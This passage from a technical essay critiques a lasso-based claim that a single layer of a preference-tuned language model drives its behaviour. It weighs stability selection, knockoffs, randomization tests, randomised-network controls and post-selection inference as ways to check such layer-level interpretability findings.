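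Layers are harder to divide into clusters because their similarity fades gradually with depth, so there is no obvious place to cut. In the test case at ρ = 0.9, a cluster of layers 6 to 10 would get about 80% of the votes. If the analyst had instead cut the stack into four equal blocks, layers 5 to 8 would get about 65% and layers 9 to 12 most of the rest. The analyst should fix the clusters before looking at the outcome, because afterward they could easily draw a boundary around whichever layers did well.

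Grouping also weakens the guarantee. With four clusters and one selection per run, the average selection probability is 1/4, and the bound at a threshold of 0.6 is 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, which rules out nothing. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the bound to 0.31. A large cluster can also get many votes by chance. If all sixteen layers were equally likely to win, a cluster of five would get 31% of the votes. Layers 6 to 10 got 41% at ρ = 0.99, which is not far above that.

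*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) avoids clusters by measuring how similar two selections are, based on the sets of predictions each can produce. For two single predictors with correlation ρ, the similarity is ρ². The models {8} and {9} have no layer in common, but their similarity is 0.81 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.98 at ρ = 0.99.

A layer's stability is then its average similarity to the layers selected in the half-samples, so a vote for layer 9 counts almost fully towards layer 8. In the test case, the expected stability of layer 8 is about 0.78 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.93 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.99 its neighbours score about the same and even layer 1 scores about 0.86, so all sixteen layers would pass a threshold of 0.8.

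The method presents sixteen alternative models, each with one layer. It does not combine the layers into one model, because it scores a set of predictors by its least stable direction. For the pair of layers 8 and 9, that direction is the difference between their distances, and a half-sample that selects only one layer captures this difference poorly. A list of interchangeable models is a reasonable answer when the data are not enough to distinguish the layers.

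Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with synthetic data, using a threshold of 0.8 for every method. Ordinary stability selection chose no predictors and had a test error of 17.38. Cluster stability selection chose 8, with an error of 9.20, and the subspace method chose 12, with an error of 0.32. These runs used a method that looks for the best-fitting set of predictors up to a given size, rather than the lasso.

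Zhang and colleagues ran a second simulation with 200 predictors and thresholds chosen on validation data. The lasso's test error was 0.19 without resampling and with each of the three resampling methods. Resampling did cut the lasso's false positives from 4.52 to about 1 on their graded measure. An analyst should therefore not expect the large gap in the first example from every lasso.

Another approach tries to make the lasso itself more stable. In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) first rank the predictors with a method that accounts for correlation, then multiply the penalty on the predictor ranked r by 1 − 1/r. The top predictor gets no penalty, so the lasso almost always keeps it. The selection therefore depends on the ranking being right, as Nouraie and colleagues acknowledge. As with the adaptive lasso, first-step estimates from the same 80 prompts will often put layer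 7 ahead of layer 8.

### Resampling elsewhere in interpretability

Interpretability researchers rarely report this kind of check. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) carried out a large one on circuit discovery in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. A circuit is the small set of connections between a network's components that produces a given behaviour. Researchers usually find it by estimating how much each connection matters on a set of prompts and keeping the most important ones.

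The three models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version, the last two being the pair Chaudhury compared. The tasks were working out who receives something in a sentence, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year. For each combination of model and task, Méloux and colleagues resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 bootstrap datasets, and searched for the circuit again with each one. They measured agreement between the circuits by Jaccard similarity, the overlap measure Shi and colleagues used for weight matrices.

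| What changed between runs | Mean Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample of the same prompts | 0.561 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new prompts did, probably because a bootstrap dataset contains less information than a fresh dataset of the same size. The bootstrap dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out more than a third of the originals. Circuits were less stable in the two Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference.

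The choice of method mattered even more. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the same family of methods on the Instruct model and compared each result with a typical circuit. One version had a similarity of only 0.086 on the date task, and another had 0.071 on the recipient task.

Some of this variation comes from the models themselves. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection exactly, by intervening on one connection at a time. The effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With the fast approximations that researchers normally use, it often exceeded the mean.

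These results cover individual connections, of which a model has thousands, on three simple language tasks. Results could be more stable for whole layers and less stable for human preferences. But the study shows that a causal method can also give unstable results, so a lasso result could be unreliable even if it agrees with a single patching experiment.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard similarity under bootstrap resampling is above 0.8. When each run selects one layer, the similarity is 1 if two runs match and 0 otherwise, so the mean is the probability that two runs agree. In the test case, regressions on two separate halves of the data select the same layer about 23% of the time at ρ = 0.9 and 7% at ρ = 0.99. With this much data, a correct claim about layer 8 would therefore fall far short of the 0.8 threshold.

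### Possible results for layer 8

An analyst with Chaudhury's table of distances could run stability selection with one vote per half-sample. If layer 8 got more than 90% of the votes, the claim would be considerably stronger. This happens in at most 2% of samples in the test case at ρ = 0.99, so it would suggest that the real layers are less correlated or the effect is stronger than in the test case. The main remaining worry would be that a single neighbour is nearly identical to layer 8 and got fewer votes by chance. The correlations of layer 8 with layers 7 and 9 would show whether this is plausible, and a new set of prompts would test it directly.

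If layer 8 got the most votes but fewer than 60%, and layers 6 to 10 together got nearly all of them, the data would support a claim about the middle of the network but not about layer 8 in particular. This would fit Chaudhury's patching results, where the effect covered a range of middle layers.

If votes are scattered over the whole stack, the distances may not predict the outcome, or they may be too similar for the regression to separate. The error on held-out prompts distinguishes these cases, because the regression would predict better than the mean only in the second. Scattered votes are also typically uneven. With no effect and ρ = 0.99, the first and last layers would be selected most often, about 14% of the time each, because each has similar layers on only one side. Layer 8 would be selected about 4% of the time.

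It would also be worth repeating the published procedure exactly, including cross-validation, on every half-sample. If many runs kept no layers and others kept five, the single nonzero coefficient in Chaudhury's table would depend heavily on the penalty level that cross-validation happened to choose. The analyst should record the sign of layer 8's coefficient in each run. If the sign changed from run to run, the puzzling −0.18 could be noise. If it was negative nearly every time, the sign would not depend on a few prompts, and the claim would have to be reconciled with it.

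## Knockoffs: testing layers against synthetic copies

Stability selection measures how often the lasso picks a layer, but not how often it would pick a layer that has no effect but the same correlations with the other layers. Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, provide that comparison by building a synthetic copy of every predictor. Each copy, or knockoff, correlates with the other predictors exactly as the original does, but is built without using the outcome, so it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the originals contain. If the lasso doesn't favor layer 8 over its knockoff, the data give no reason to think that layer 8 matters.

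The method keeps the false discovery rate at or below a limit q that the analyst chooses, often 10% or 20%. This rate is the expected share of selections that are wrong, where the share counts as zero if nothing is selected.

### How the method works

With sixteen layers and 80 prompts, the steps are:

1. Standardise the distances and compute their correlations.
2. Build a copy of each layer's distances. The copy of layer 8 must correlate with every other layer, and with every other layer's copy, exactly as layer 8 does. Its correlation with layer 8 itself is 1 − s, and the analyst wants s to be as large as possible.
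3. Run the lasso on all 32 columns, lowering the penalty from a high value, and record the penalty level at which each column enters.
4. Give each layer a score W. Its size is the higher of the two entry levels, and its sign is positive if the original entered first and negative if the copy did.
5. Select every layer whose score reaches a threshold T.

Each copy combines the original columns with a new component that is uncorrelated with all of them. This construction needs at least two observations per predictor, so 80 prompts are more than enough for sixteen layers.

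If a layer has no effect, swapping it with its copy makes no difference that the lasso could detect. The copy is then as likely to enter first as the original, so the sign of W is a fair coin flip. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many irrelevant layers have large positive scores. The version called knockoff+ sets T to the smallest t for which

(1 + number of layers with W ≤ −t) / (number of layers with W ≥ t) ≤ q

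If 40 predictors score at least t and 3 score −t or lower, for example, the estimated share of wrong selections is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%. Barber and Candès prove that knockoff+ keeps the false discovery rate at or below q for any correlations and any true coefficients, as long as the outcome is linear in the predictors with normal noise.

Shuffling each column across prompts is a simpler way to make copies, but it doesn't work when predictors are correlated. In the one-layer test case at ρ = 0.9, layer 7 correlates with the outcome at 0.40 only because it resembles layer 8. A shuffled copy of layer 7 loses that resemblance, so layer 7 would nearly always beat its copy. Barber and Candès simulated 100 predictors, 30 of which mattered, with every pair correlated at 0.3. At a target false discovery rate of 20%, the actual rate was 12% with knockoffs and 46% with shuffled copies.

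### Which assumptions layer distances could meet

Barber and Candès treat the predictors as fixed and assume the outcome is a linear function of the distances plus independent normal noise with the same variance on every prompt. This assumption is doubtful for Chaudhury's patch effects. If they are sums over tokens, long responses probably have noisier effects than short ones.

*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) reverses the assumptions with model-X knockoffs. The outcome can depend on the predictors in any way, but the observations must be independent draws from one population and the analyst must know the predictors' joint distribution. Swapping any set of layers with their copies must leave the joint distribution of layers and copies unchanged. If the predictors are jointly normal, matching means and correlations is enough.

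Layer distances suit this version fairly well. Candès and colleagues recommend it when there are many observations of the predictors without outcomes, and measuring distances takes only one run of each model per prompt, with no patching. An analyst could compute distances for 20,000 prompts from the same dataset, fit a joint distribution to them, and use it to make copies for the 80 prompts with patch effects. A normal distribution might fit poorly, since distances can't be negative and prompts about helpfulness may differ from prompts about avoiding harm. Taking logarithms and fitting a separate distribution for each kind of prompt would probably help.

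In the model-X setting, a predictor is irrelevant if knowing it doesn't help predict the outcome once we know all the other predictors. This definition is strict when predictors are near copies of each other. If two layers had identical distances, both would count as irrelevant, because neither would add information to the other. All three layers of the toy network would also count as irrelevant.

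### Ten layers or none

The 1 in the knockoff+ formula prevents the method from selecting only a few layers when q is low. Even if no copy beats its original, the ratio is 1 divided by the number of selections, so the method must select at least 1/q predictors for the ratio to be q or less. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, knockoff+ must select at least ten of the sixteen layers or none. At 20%, it must select at least five or none. It could select a single layer only at q = 100%, which puts no limit on the false discovery rate.

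*Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (Luo, Fithian and Lei, 2022) points out that knockoff+ at a 10% target false discovery rate must select at least ten layers or none, however strong the evidence is. It couldn't select layer 8 alone even if that layer had a p-value of one in a million in an ordinary regression. A selection of ten layers would hardly support a claim that one layer matters.

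In the test case, knockoff+ at 10% controls false discoveries by almost always selecting nothing. It can select layers only if the ten largest scores are all positive, because a single negative score among them would raise the minimum to twenty selections, and there are only sixteen layers. At least nine of those ten scores belong to irrelevant layers and have random signs, so the chance that all ten are positive is at most 1/2⁹, or about 0.2%.

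Barber and Candès also describe a version without the added 1, which can select a single predictor. However, its guarantee is nearly empty for such short lists. It limits the average of

wrong selections / (all selections + 1/q)

With q = 10%, a procedure that selected only one layer, always a wrong one, would score 1/11, or 9%, and pass. If no layer mattered, this version would select at least one layer in half of all samples, whenever the score largest in absolute value was positive. The problem also appears in Barber and Candès's simulations, which used 1,000 predictors with the same pattern of correlations as the test case. At ρ = 0.9, both versions typically selected fewer than five predictors, and the version without the 1 had a false discovery rate of 27% against a target of 20%.

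Controlling a different error rate doesn't solve the problem either. *Familywise Error Rate Control via Knockoffs* (Janson and Su, 2015) uses the same kind of copies to limit the probability of making k or more wrong selections. Suppose an analyst goes down the layers from the largest score and stops at the first negative one. Each irrelevant layer has an even chance of ending the list, so the chance of k or more wrong selections is at most 1/2ᵏ. This bound is 50% for one or more wrong layers and falls below 10% only for four or more. One copy per layer therefore provides too little evidence to support a claim about a single layer.

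### Copies that are too close

Correlation between layers causes a separate problem. If layers 7 and 8 correlate at ρ = 0.99, the copy of layer 8 must also correlate with layer 7 at 0.99. Layer 8 and its copy are then both nearly equal to layer 7, so they must be nearly equal to each other. With layer 7 as the only other layer, the correlation between layer 8 and its copy can't be lower than 2ρ² − 1, or 0.96.

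With all fifteen other layers included, the limit tightens to 1 − 2/VIF, where VIF is the variance inflation factor of layer 8. This limit applies to every valid knockoff construction and is 0.79 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.98 at ρ = 0.99.

The simplest construction gives every layer the same s, which can't exceed 1 or twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation table. In the test case, that eigenvalue is about 0.053 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.0051 at ρ = 0.99. Even with the largest allowed s, the copies correlate with their originals at 0.89 and 0.99, so a layer's copy is about as close to it as the next layer is. In a sample of 80 prompts, the smallest eigenvalue is lower on average than the true one, which makes the copies even closer to their originals.

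How often layer 8 scores higher than its copy depends on this correlation. Barber and Candès allow a score that compares how strongly the original and the copy correlate with the outcome. For this score, the earlier formula for layers 7 and 8 applies, with the copy in place of layer 7.

| | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of layer 8 with its equal-strength copy | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Chance that layer 8 beats this copy | 85% | 62% |
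| Lowest possible correlation with any valid copy | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Chance that layer 8 beats that copy | 93% | 67% |

At ρ = 0.99, the one relevant layer beats its synthetic copy only slightly more often than the fifteen irrelevant layers, which each beat theirs 50% of the time.

Choosing the copies more carefully can't do much to change this. One construction from Barber and Candès uses semidefinite programming, an optimisation method, to minimise the average correlation between originals and copies. In a simulation with independent predictors, it raised the power of knockoff+ (the share of relevant predictors it found) from 61.0% to 61.5%. In the test case, it would mainly help the first and last layers, because the layers in between all have nearly the same relation to their neighbours. An analyst could instead push the copy of layer 8 to its limit of 0.98, but the copies of layers 7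 and 9 would then have to be identical to their originals, so the method could never select either layer.

### Remedies that suit sixteen layers

Luo and colleagues remove the lower limit on the number of selections. Their calibrated knockoffs keep everything that ordinary knockoffs select, then apply a fallback test to the remaining predictors, such as one based on the t-statistic. For each predictor, they calculate how much an extra selection would add to the false discovery rate if the predictor had no effect, and set the test's threshold so that the total stays within q. When ordinary knockoffs select nothing, almost all of q is left for the fallback tests.

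Luo and colleagues illustrate the gain with 200 simulated clinical trials, each comparing five drugs with one control group. Of the 1,000 drugs, 10 worked. At a false discovery rate of 20%, ordinary knockoffs found many more of them than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method based on p-values. At stricter rates, ordinary knockoffs lost this advantage because the minimum number of drugs they had to select became too large. Calibrated knockoffs did better than both methods.

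This method could select layer 8 alone, but the correlation would still limit its power. Dividing the 10% allowance evenly among sixteen layers would give each fallback test a level of about 0.6%. An ordinary regression test at that level detects layer 8 in about 7% of samples at ρ = 0.9 and 1% at ρ = 0.99. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partly overcomes the problem of copies that are too close to the originals.

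Another remedy is to make several copies of each predictor, which lowers the minimum number of selections. But Luo and colleagues note that this makes the copies even more similar to the originals, so it is a poor choice for neighbouring layers.

The conditional randomization test, which Candès and colleagues propose alongside model-X knockoffs, suits sixteen layers better. It tests one layer at a time:

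1. Compute a measure of layer 8's importance, such as the absolute value of its lasso coefficient.
2. Replace layer 8's distances with random draws from their distribution given the other fifteen layers, leave everything else unchanged, and compute the measure again.
3. Repeat this K times. The p-value is (1 + the number of draws with at least as large a value) / (K + 1).

If layer 8 adds no information about the outcome beyond the other layers, its real distances are one more draw from the same distribution as the synthetic ones, and the p-value is valid however the distances relate to the outcome. The smallest possible p-value is 1/2 with K = 1, as with a single knockoff, and 0.001 with K = 999. The test makes copies only of layer 8, and these only have to follow its distribution given the other layers.

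Candès and colleagues regard the amount of computation as the test's main drawback, because genetics problems can have hundreds of thousands of predictors. Sixteen layers with 999 draws each require about 16,000 small lasso fits, which a laptop can do in minutes. Testing all sixteen layers at an overall error rate of 10% requires a p-value of at most 0.1/16, or 0.00625, so K, the number of draws per layer, must be at least 159.

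The next table shows the power of this test in the test case, assuming the analyst knows the exact distribution of the distances and uses a measure that fully removes the influence of the other layers.

| Chance that the test detects layer 8 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing layer 8 alone, at 5% | 30% | 7% |
| Testing all sixteen layers, at 10% overall | 10% | 1% |

These figures are about the same as for an ordinary regression, because both methods measure what layer 8 adds to its neighbours. Unlike ordinary regression, the randomization test doesn't need a linear model or normal noise. Candès and colleagues note that a test of simple correlation has more power when only one predictor matters. In the test case, the correlation test would detect layer 8 in about 99% of samples, but at ρ = 0.99 it would flag layer 7 almost as often.

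Both knockoffs and randomization tests use random draws, so two analysts with the same data can get different answers. A larger K reduces this variation in the randomization test. For knockoffs, the analyst can combine results from many sets of copies, as in the derandomized knockoffs that Lee and Ren (2024) use in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*. This gives each layer an e-value, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the layer has no effect. For a single layer out of sixteen to qualify on its own at a false discovery rate of 10%, its e-value must be at least 16/0.1, or 160. Lee and Ren use the same kind of calibration as Luo and colleagues to raise the e-values while keeping the guarantee, so layers can reach such thresholds more easily.

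An analyst who wants to test one layer should therefore use the conditional randomization test, or an ordinary regression test if the linear model is plausible. With 80 prompts, neither test can separate layers that correlate at 0.99. Testing groups of neighbouring layers would be easier but would give a less specific answer.

### Knockoffs on sparse-autoencoder features

Knockoffs suit problems with more candidates and longer lists of selections. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) describes the first use of model-X knockoffs in interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers look for features that stand for recognisable concepts, but with thousands of candidates, many will correlate with any given concept by chance.

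The study used Pythia-70M, a small language model, with a dictionary of 32,768 features for the residual stream at one layer. Enkhbayar recorded the features on 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and kept the 512 features with the highest average activation. A logistic regression with a lasso penalty then predicted the label from these features and their 512 copies. At a target rate of 10%, knockoff+ selected 129 features, well above the minimum of ten.

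The guarantee assumes, though, that exchanging a feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, but sparse features are far from normal. One of the highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of inputs and exactly zero on the rest, while a normal copy is almost never exactly zero. Exchanging the two therefore changes the joint distribution, so irrelevant features may not have random signs, and the true false discovery rate could be above or below 10%. Candès and colleagues found some robustness to imperfect copies, but they describe that evidence as preliminary.

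Enkhbayar could have checked the guarantee with a simulation that keeps the real activations, generates artificial labels from a known subset of features, and counts how many of the selected features are wrong. Reporting how closely the copies resemble the originals would also help, because the study used equal-strength copies, and Candès and colleagues warn that these tend to be nearly indistinguishable from the originals when there are many predictors.

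All the results come from a single random draw of the copies. Another draw would give a somewhat different list, and without repeated runs it's unclear how many of the 129 features would stay on it. The 10% limit on errors applies to the average over draws, so more than 10% of this particular list could be wrong, contrary to what the paper suggests.

Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the 512 features carry no relevant signal, but a relevant feature can still miss the threshold. Of the scores, 332 were positive and at most 180 were negative. If the copies were valid, irrelevant features would contribute about equally to both groups, so the excess of at least 152 positive scores would have to come from relevant features. At least about 30% of the features would then be relevant, give or take a few percentage points.

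The paper calls the features with the most negative scores "actively misleading". This misreads the method, because half the irrelevant features should have negative scores by chance, and the threshold relies on this. With a new set of copies, many of these features would probably have positive scores. The paper's signal-to-noise ratio of 5.4 is also weak evidence. It divides the average score of the selected features by the average size of the rejected ones, and since the method selects the highest scores, this ratio would be well above 1 even if the data were pure noise.

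The word "real" in the title is too strong for what the test can show. A selected feature helps predict the label given the other 511 features in the analysis. The labels describe the reviews, not the model's behaviour, so the feature may carry information about sentiment that the model never uses. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions. A real sentiment feature could also fail the test if the dictionary contains a near duplicate, just as layer 8 can fail because of layer 7.

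### Randomised networks as a control for the whole method

A knockoff is a negative control for one predictor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing the whole analysis by running it on a network that can't contain the mechanism and checking whether the analysis still finds it. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

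The simplest control network has the same architecture as the real one but random weights. The analyst applies the method to B such networks and computes a p-value with the formula from the conditional randomization test, treating each network as one draw. With 20 networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is just below 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests on probes, which are simple models trained to read some property from a network's activations. Each test used 100 randomised networks:

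- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT did much better than guessing. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in the randomised networks.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the randomised networks.
- For the locations of places, the test randomised the layers of Pythia-160M but kept its trained token vectors. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. After the random layers, the probes still explained 38%. The trained model was clearly better than this only in its last layers.

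BERT's activations can still contain information about sentiment despite these results, because much of that information is already in the words and random layers pass it on. The control separates what the trained layers add from what was already in the words, which comparing a probe with guessing can't do.

A good control for Chaudhury's analysis would keep the base model and make imitation tuned models by adding random weight changes of the same size as the real ones at each layer. This would be better than using completely random weights, which would leave both models without sensible preferences. The analyst would then repeat the patching and the lasso on each imitation. If the lasso often kept a single middle layer, the published result would probably reflect the architecture or the regression, and would be little evidence about preference tuning. A stricter control would fine-tune the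 base model on preference pairs with randomly swapped labels, which requires a training run for each imitation but preserves most other effects of training.

A faster control, which takes seconds, is to shuffle the patch effects across the 80 prompts and rerun the lasso with cross-validation. This would show how often it keeps exactly one layer when the distances predict nothing, and would address the worry that layer 8's small coefficient is noise.

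None of these controls compares layer 8 with layer 7. The published analysis could pass all of them and still select the wrong layer, because a real effect at layer 7 would also produce results that random networks don't. Knockoffs and the conditional randomization test do compare neighbouring layers, but they have little power when the layers are highly correlated.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to illustrate a related problem. An input of 0 or 1 is copied to two components, A and B, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing A leaves the behaviour unchanged, and so does removing B, so an analyst could claim that A alone produces it or that B alone does. Testing more inputs can't show which claim is right, because A and B always have the same value. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that A affects the output,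 and the same test works for B. A regression on activation distances includes no such intervention, since it only uses prompts on which neighbouring layers move almost together.

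## Significance tests after the lasso has chosen

Chaudhury calls layer 8's coefficient significant without reporting a test. Many analysts would test it by fitting an ordinary regression with layer 8's distance as the only predictor. The regression gives a p-value, the probability of a slope at least this steep if the distance and the outcome were unrelated, but the calculation assumes that the analyst picked layer 8 before seeing the data. The lasso picked it because its slope was steep in these 80 prompts, so a test on the same prompts will tend to find a steep slope whether or not a real association exists.

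If no layer in the one-layer test case had any effect, a 5% test on the layer with the largest correlation with the outcome would still be significant in 56% of samples if the layers were uncorrelated, about 27% at ρ = 0.9 and about 10% at ρ = 0.99. Correlation between layers reduces this problem because sixteen similar layers offer fewer chances of a lucky result.

A strong penalty makes the ordinary significance test even less reliable. With 80 prompts and a noise standard deviation of 1, a single layer's slope has a standard error of 0.11. For the lasso to keep just one layer, that layer's slope must be larger than the penalty λ. If λ is 0.22 or more, the slope is at least about two standard errors from zero, so the layer always passes the test.

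In a simulation of a similar problem, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026, *Inference conditional on selection*) picked the best of several candidates and checked how often the ordinary 90% confidence interval contained that candidate's true value. The interval contained it in under 1% of datasets with no signal, 78% with a medium signal and 89% with a strong one. The ordinary interval is therefore reliable only when the signal is strong enough to make the best candidate obvious.

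### How the exact test works

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, worked out what the test should use instead. The 80 outcomes can be treated as one point in an 80-dimensional space. For a fixed penalty level and fixed distances, the lasso divides this space into polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides. All points in a polyhedron lead to the same selected layers with the same coefficient signs. If the lasso kept only layer 8, with a positive coefficient, we know which polyhedron the point lies in.

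The test then has three steps:

1. Split the outcome into layer 8's slope, c₈, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with layer 8's distance. With normal noise, the two parts are independent.
2. Hold the remainder fixed and find the values of c₈ for which the outcome stays inside the polyhedron.
3. Compare the observed slope with a normal distribution cut off at those limits, which statisticians call a truncated normal distribution.

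When only one layer survives, the limits are simple. Layer 8 enters with a positive coefficient if c₈ is above λ. Layer 7 stays out if

|e₇ + rλ| ≤ λ

where e₇ is the covariance of layer 7's distance with the remainder, and r is the correlation between the two layers. This condition doesn't involve c₈, so layer 7 has no influence on the limits, however similar it is to layer 8. The only limit is λ itself. For the hypothesis that layer 8 has no association with the outcome, the one-sided p-value is

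p = (1 − Φ(c₈/s)) / (1 − Φ(λ/s)), with s = σ/√n

In the test case, with a slope of exactly 0.5, the ordinary one-sided p-value is about 4 in a million. If the analyst had fixed λ at 0.33 in advance, the adjusted p-value would be 0.0025, which is weaker evidence but still convincing.

The test is exact if the noise is normal with a known variance that is the same for every prompt. With 80 prompts and 16 layers, the residuals of the full regression give a reasonable estimate of the variance. As with knockoffs, the equal-variance assumption is doubtful for Chaudhury's patch effects.

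Lee and colleagues applied the method to the data on 442 diabetes patients, and the lasso selected four variables. For those with strong effects, the adjusted intervals were almost the same as the ordinary ones. For one blood measurement, the ordinary interval excluded zero but the adjusted interval included it.

### Layers that barely survive

An adjusted interval becomes very wide when the estimated slope is only just above the cut-off, λ. Even if the true slope were far below λ, nearly all of the rare samples that passed the cut-off would have estimates just above it, so such an estimate is compatible with a huge range of true slopes.

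When the lasso keeps only one predictor, the size of that predictor's coefficient is its distance from the cut-off, because the lasso shrinks the slope by λ. Chaudhury's coefficient is −0.18, so layer 8 cleared the cut-off by 0.18, although the paper doesn't report λ. If the noise in the patch effects had a standard deviation of 20, the slope's standard error would be 2.2, and that margin would be less than a tenth of a standard error. If λ had also been fixed in advance, the adjusted 95% interval would be about 104 units long, compared with 9 for the ordinary interval. The adjusted one-sided p-value would be at least 0.68 for every λ from 0.1 to 10. Even at λ = 10, it would fall to 0.05 only if the noise had a standard deviation below about 7, which seems small next to a mean effect of 160.

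At λ = 10 this conclusion is too harsh. The slope would be −10.18, and an ordinary test would give a p-value of about 3 in a million. Almost all of that evidence comes from a layer passing such a high cut-off at all, which the adjusted test excludes because it conditions on the selection.

Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, proved that these intervals have infinite average length when the analyst conditions on both the selected predictors and their signs. An interval's length grows like 1 divided by the slope's distance from the cut-off, and slopes arbitrarily close to the cut-off are common enough to make the average infinite. The longest 1% of intervals are roughly ten times as long as the longest 10%. Most samples can still give short intervals. In the test case with λ = 0.15, layer 8's slope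 is usually about three standard errors above the cut-off, so the adjustment hardly matters.

Their paper makes an exception for models with a single predictor, provided that the analyst conditions on the predictor but not on its sign. This exception usually doesn't help with layer 8 in the test case, because a valid interval of this kind needs both signs to be possible with the same remainder. That can happen only if e₇ is no larger than λ(1 − r), which is 0.0015 for λ = 0.15 and r = 0.99. In the test case, e₇ is typically ten times that size, so usually only one sign is possible.

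### When cross-validation picks the penalty

All of this assumes that the analyst fixed λ before seeing the outcome. Cross-validation uses the outcome to pick λ, so a different outcome could have led to a different λ as well as a different layer. Plugging the chosen λ into the formula above does not account for how it was chosen.

*Unifying approach to selective inference with applications to cross-validation* (Markovic, Xia and Taylor, 2017) describes an earlier correction by Joshua Loftus that conditions on every model cross-validation fits, which is 250 models with five folds and 50 penalty levels. Conditioning on so much leaves little information for the test. Markovic and colleagues condition only on the final model and on which penalty level had the lowest error. Their mathematics requires adding random noise to the cross-validation errors before choosing the minimum, so an analyst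 has to plan for the method and can't apply it afterwards to a published table.

*Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) uses a generative model to approximate the distribution of the data given the selection. One of its examples is the lasso with a cross-validated penalty.

For a dataset this small, brute force would also work. The analyst keeps the remainder and the five folds fixed, replaces layer 8's slope with each of 1,000 values, and reruns the entire procedure on each artificial outcome. The values for which the procedure again keeps only layer 8 define the truncated distribution, so no formulas are needed. This takes minutes on a laptop, but it still requires normal noise with a known variance.

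### A valid test of the wrong layer

A correct p-value can still test the wrong hypothesis, because a regression coefficient can have two meanings. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes them. In the full-model view, the regression on all 16 layers describes how the outcome arises, and leaving a layer out amounts to setting its coefficient to zero. In the submodel view, each set of predictors has its own coefficients, which only describe associations, and the coefficient of an excluded layer is undefined. With 16 layers, each layer appears in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 models, so there are 16 × 32,768 = 524,288 submodel coefficients.

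Berk and colleagues illustrate the difference with the chance that someone buys a new gadget. Younger people may be less likely to buy it overall because they earn less, but more likely than older people with the same income. The coefficient for age then has opposite signs in the models with and without income, and both are correct. Layer 8's puzzling negative coefficient could likewise become positive if the regression included other layers or response length.

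Analysts would normally use the exact test of Lee and colleagues to test the submodel coefficient. If the lasso keeps only layer 8, this is the slope of the outcome on layer 8's distance alone. That slope includes whatever layer 8's distance predicts because it is correlated with other layers' distances. The next table shows the t-value (the coefficient divided by its standard error) to expect in the test case.

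| Coefficient | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, only predictor | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Layer 9, only predictor | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Layer 1, only predictor | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Layer 8, with the other fifteen layers | 1.3 | 0.4 |

At ρ = 0.99, if the lasso picks layer 9 by mistake, its expected t-value is 4.4, and even layer 1 would look highly significant. These results are valid, since the distances at layers 1 and 9 do predict the outcome, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude from them that layer 9 is the one that matters. That conclusion depends on the full-model coefficient, which is zero for layer 9. The coefficient for layer 8 is 0.5, but variance inflation makes it nearly undetectable.

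The full-model coefficient distinguishes layer 8 from layer 9, but it still doesn't support a causal claim about training, because a layer's distance includes changes carried forward from earlier layers.

### Near-ties between layers

An analyst could also test layer 8's lead, the amount by which its slope exceeds layer 7's. The method of Lee and colleagues allows this because the lead is also a weighted sum of the outcomes. To keep the calculation simple, this example has only layers 7 and 8, both with positive slopes, and the analyst picks the one with the larger correlation. If the analyst picks layer 8, its lead must be above zero, and the test has to account for this. The table gives 95% intervals for the true lead, measured in standard errors of the lead.

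| Observed lead | Ordinary interval | Interval adjusted for selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9 to 2.1 | −37 to 1.1 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | −7.0 to 2.3 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | −2.9 to 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.0 to 4.0 | −0.4 to 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 |

In the test case, when layer 8 beats layer 7, its median lead is about 1.2 standard errors at ρ = 0.9 and 0.8 at ρ = 0.99. The adjusted intervals at those values are about 1.4 and 1.7 times as long as the ordinary ones, and both include zero.

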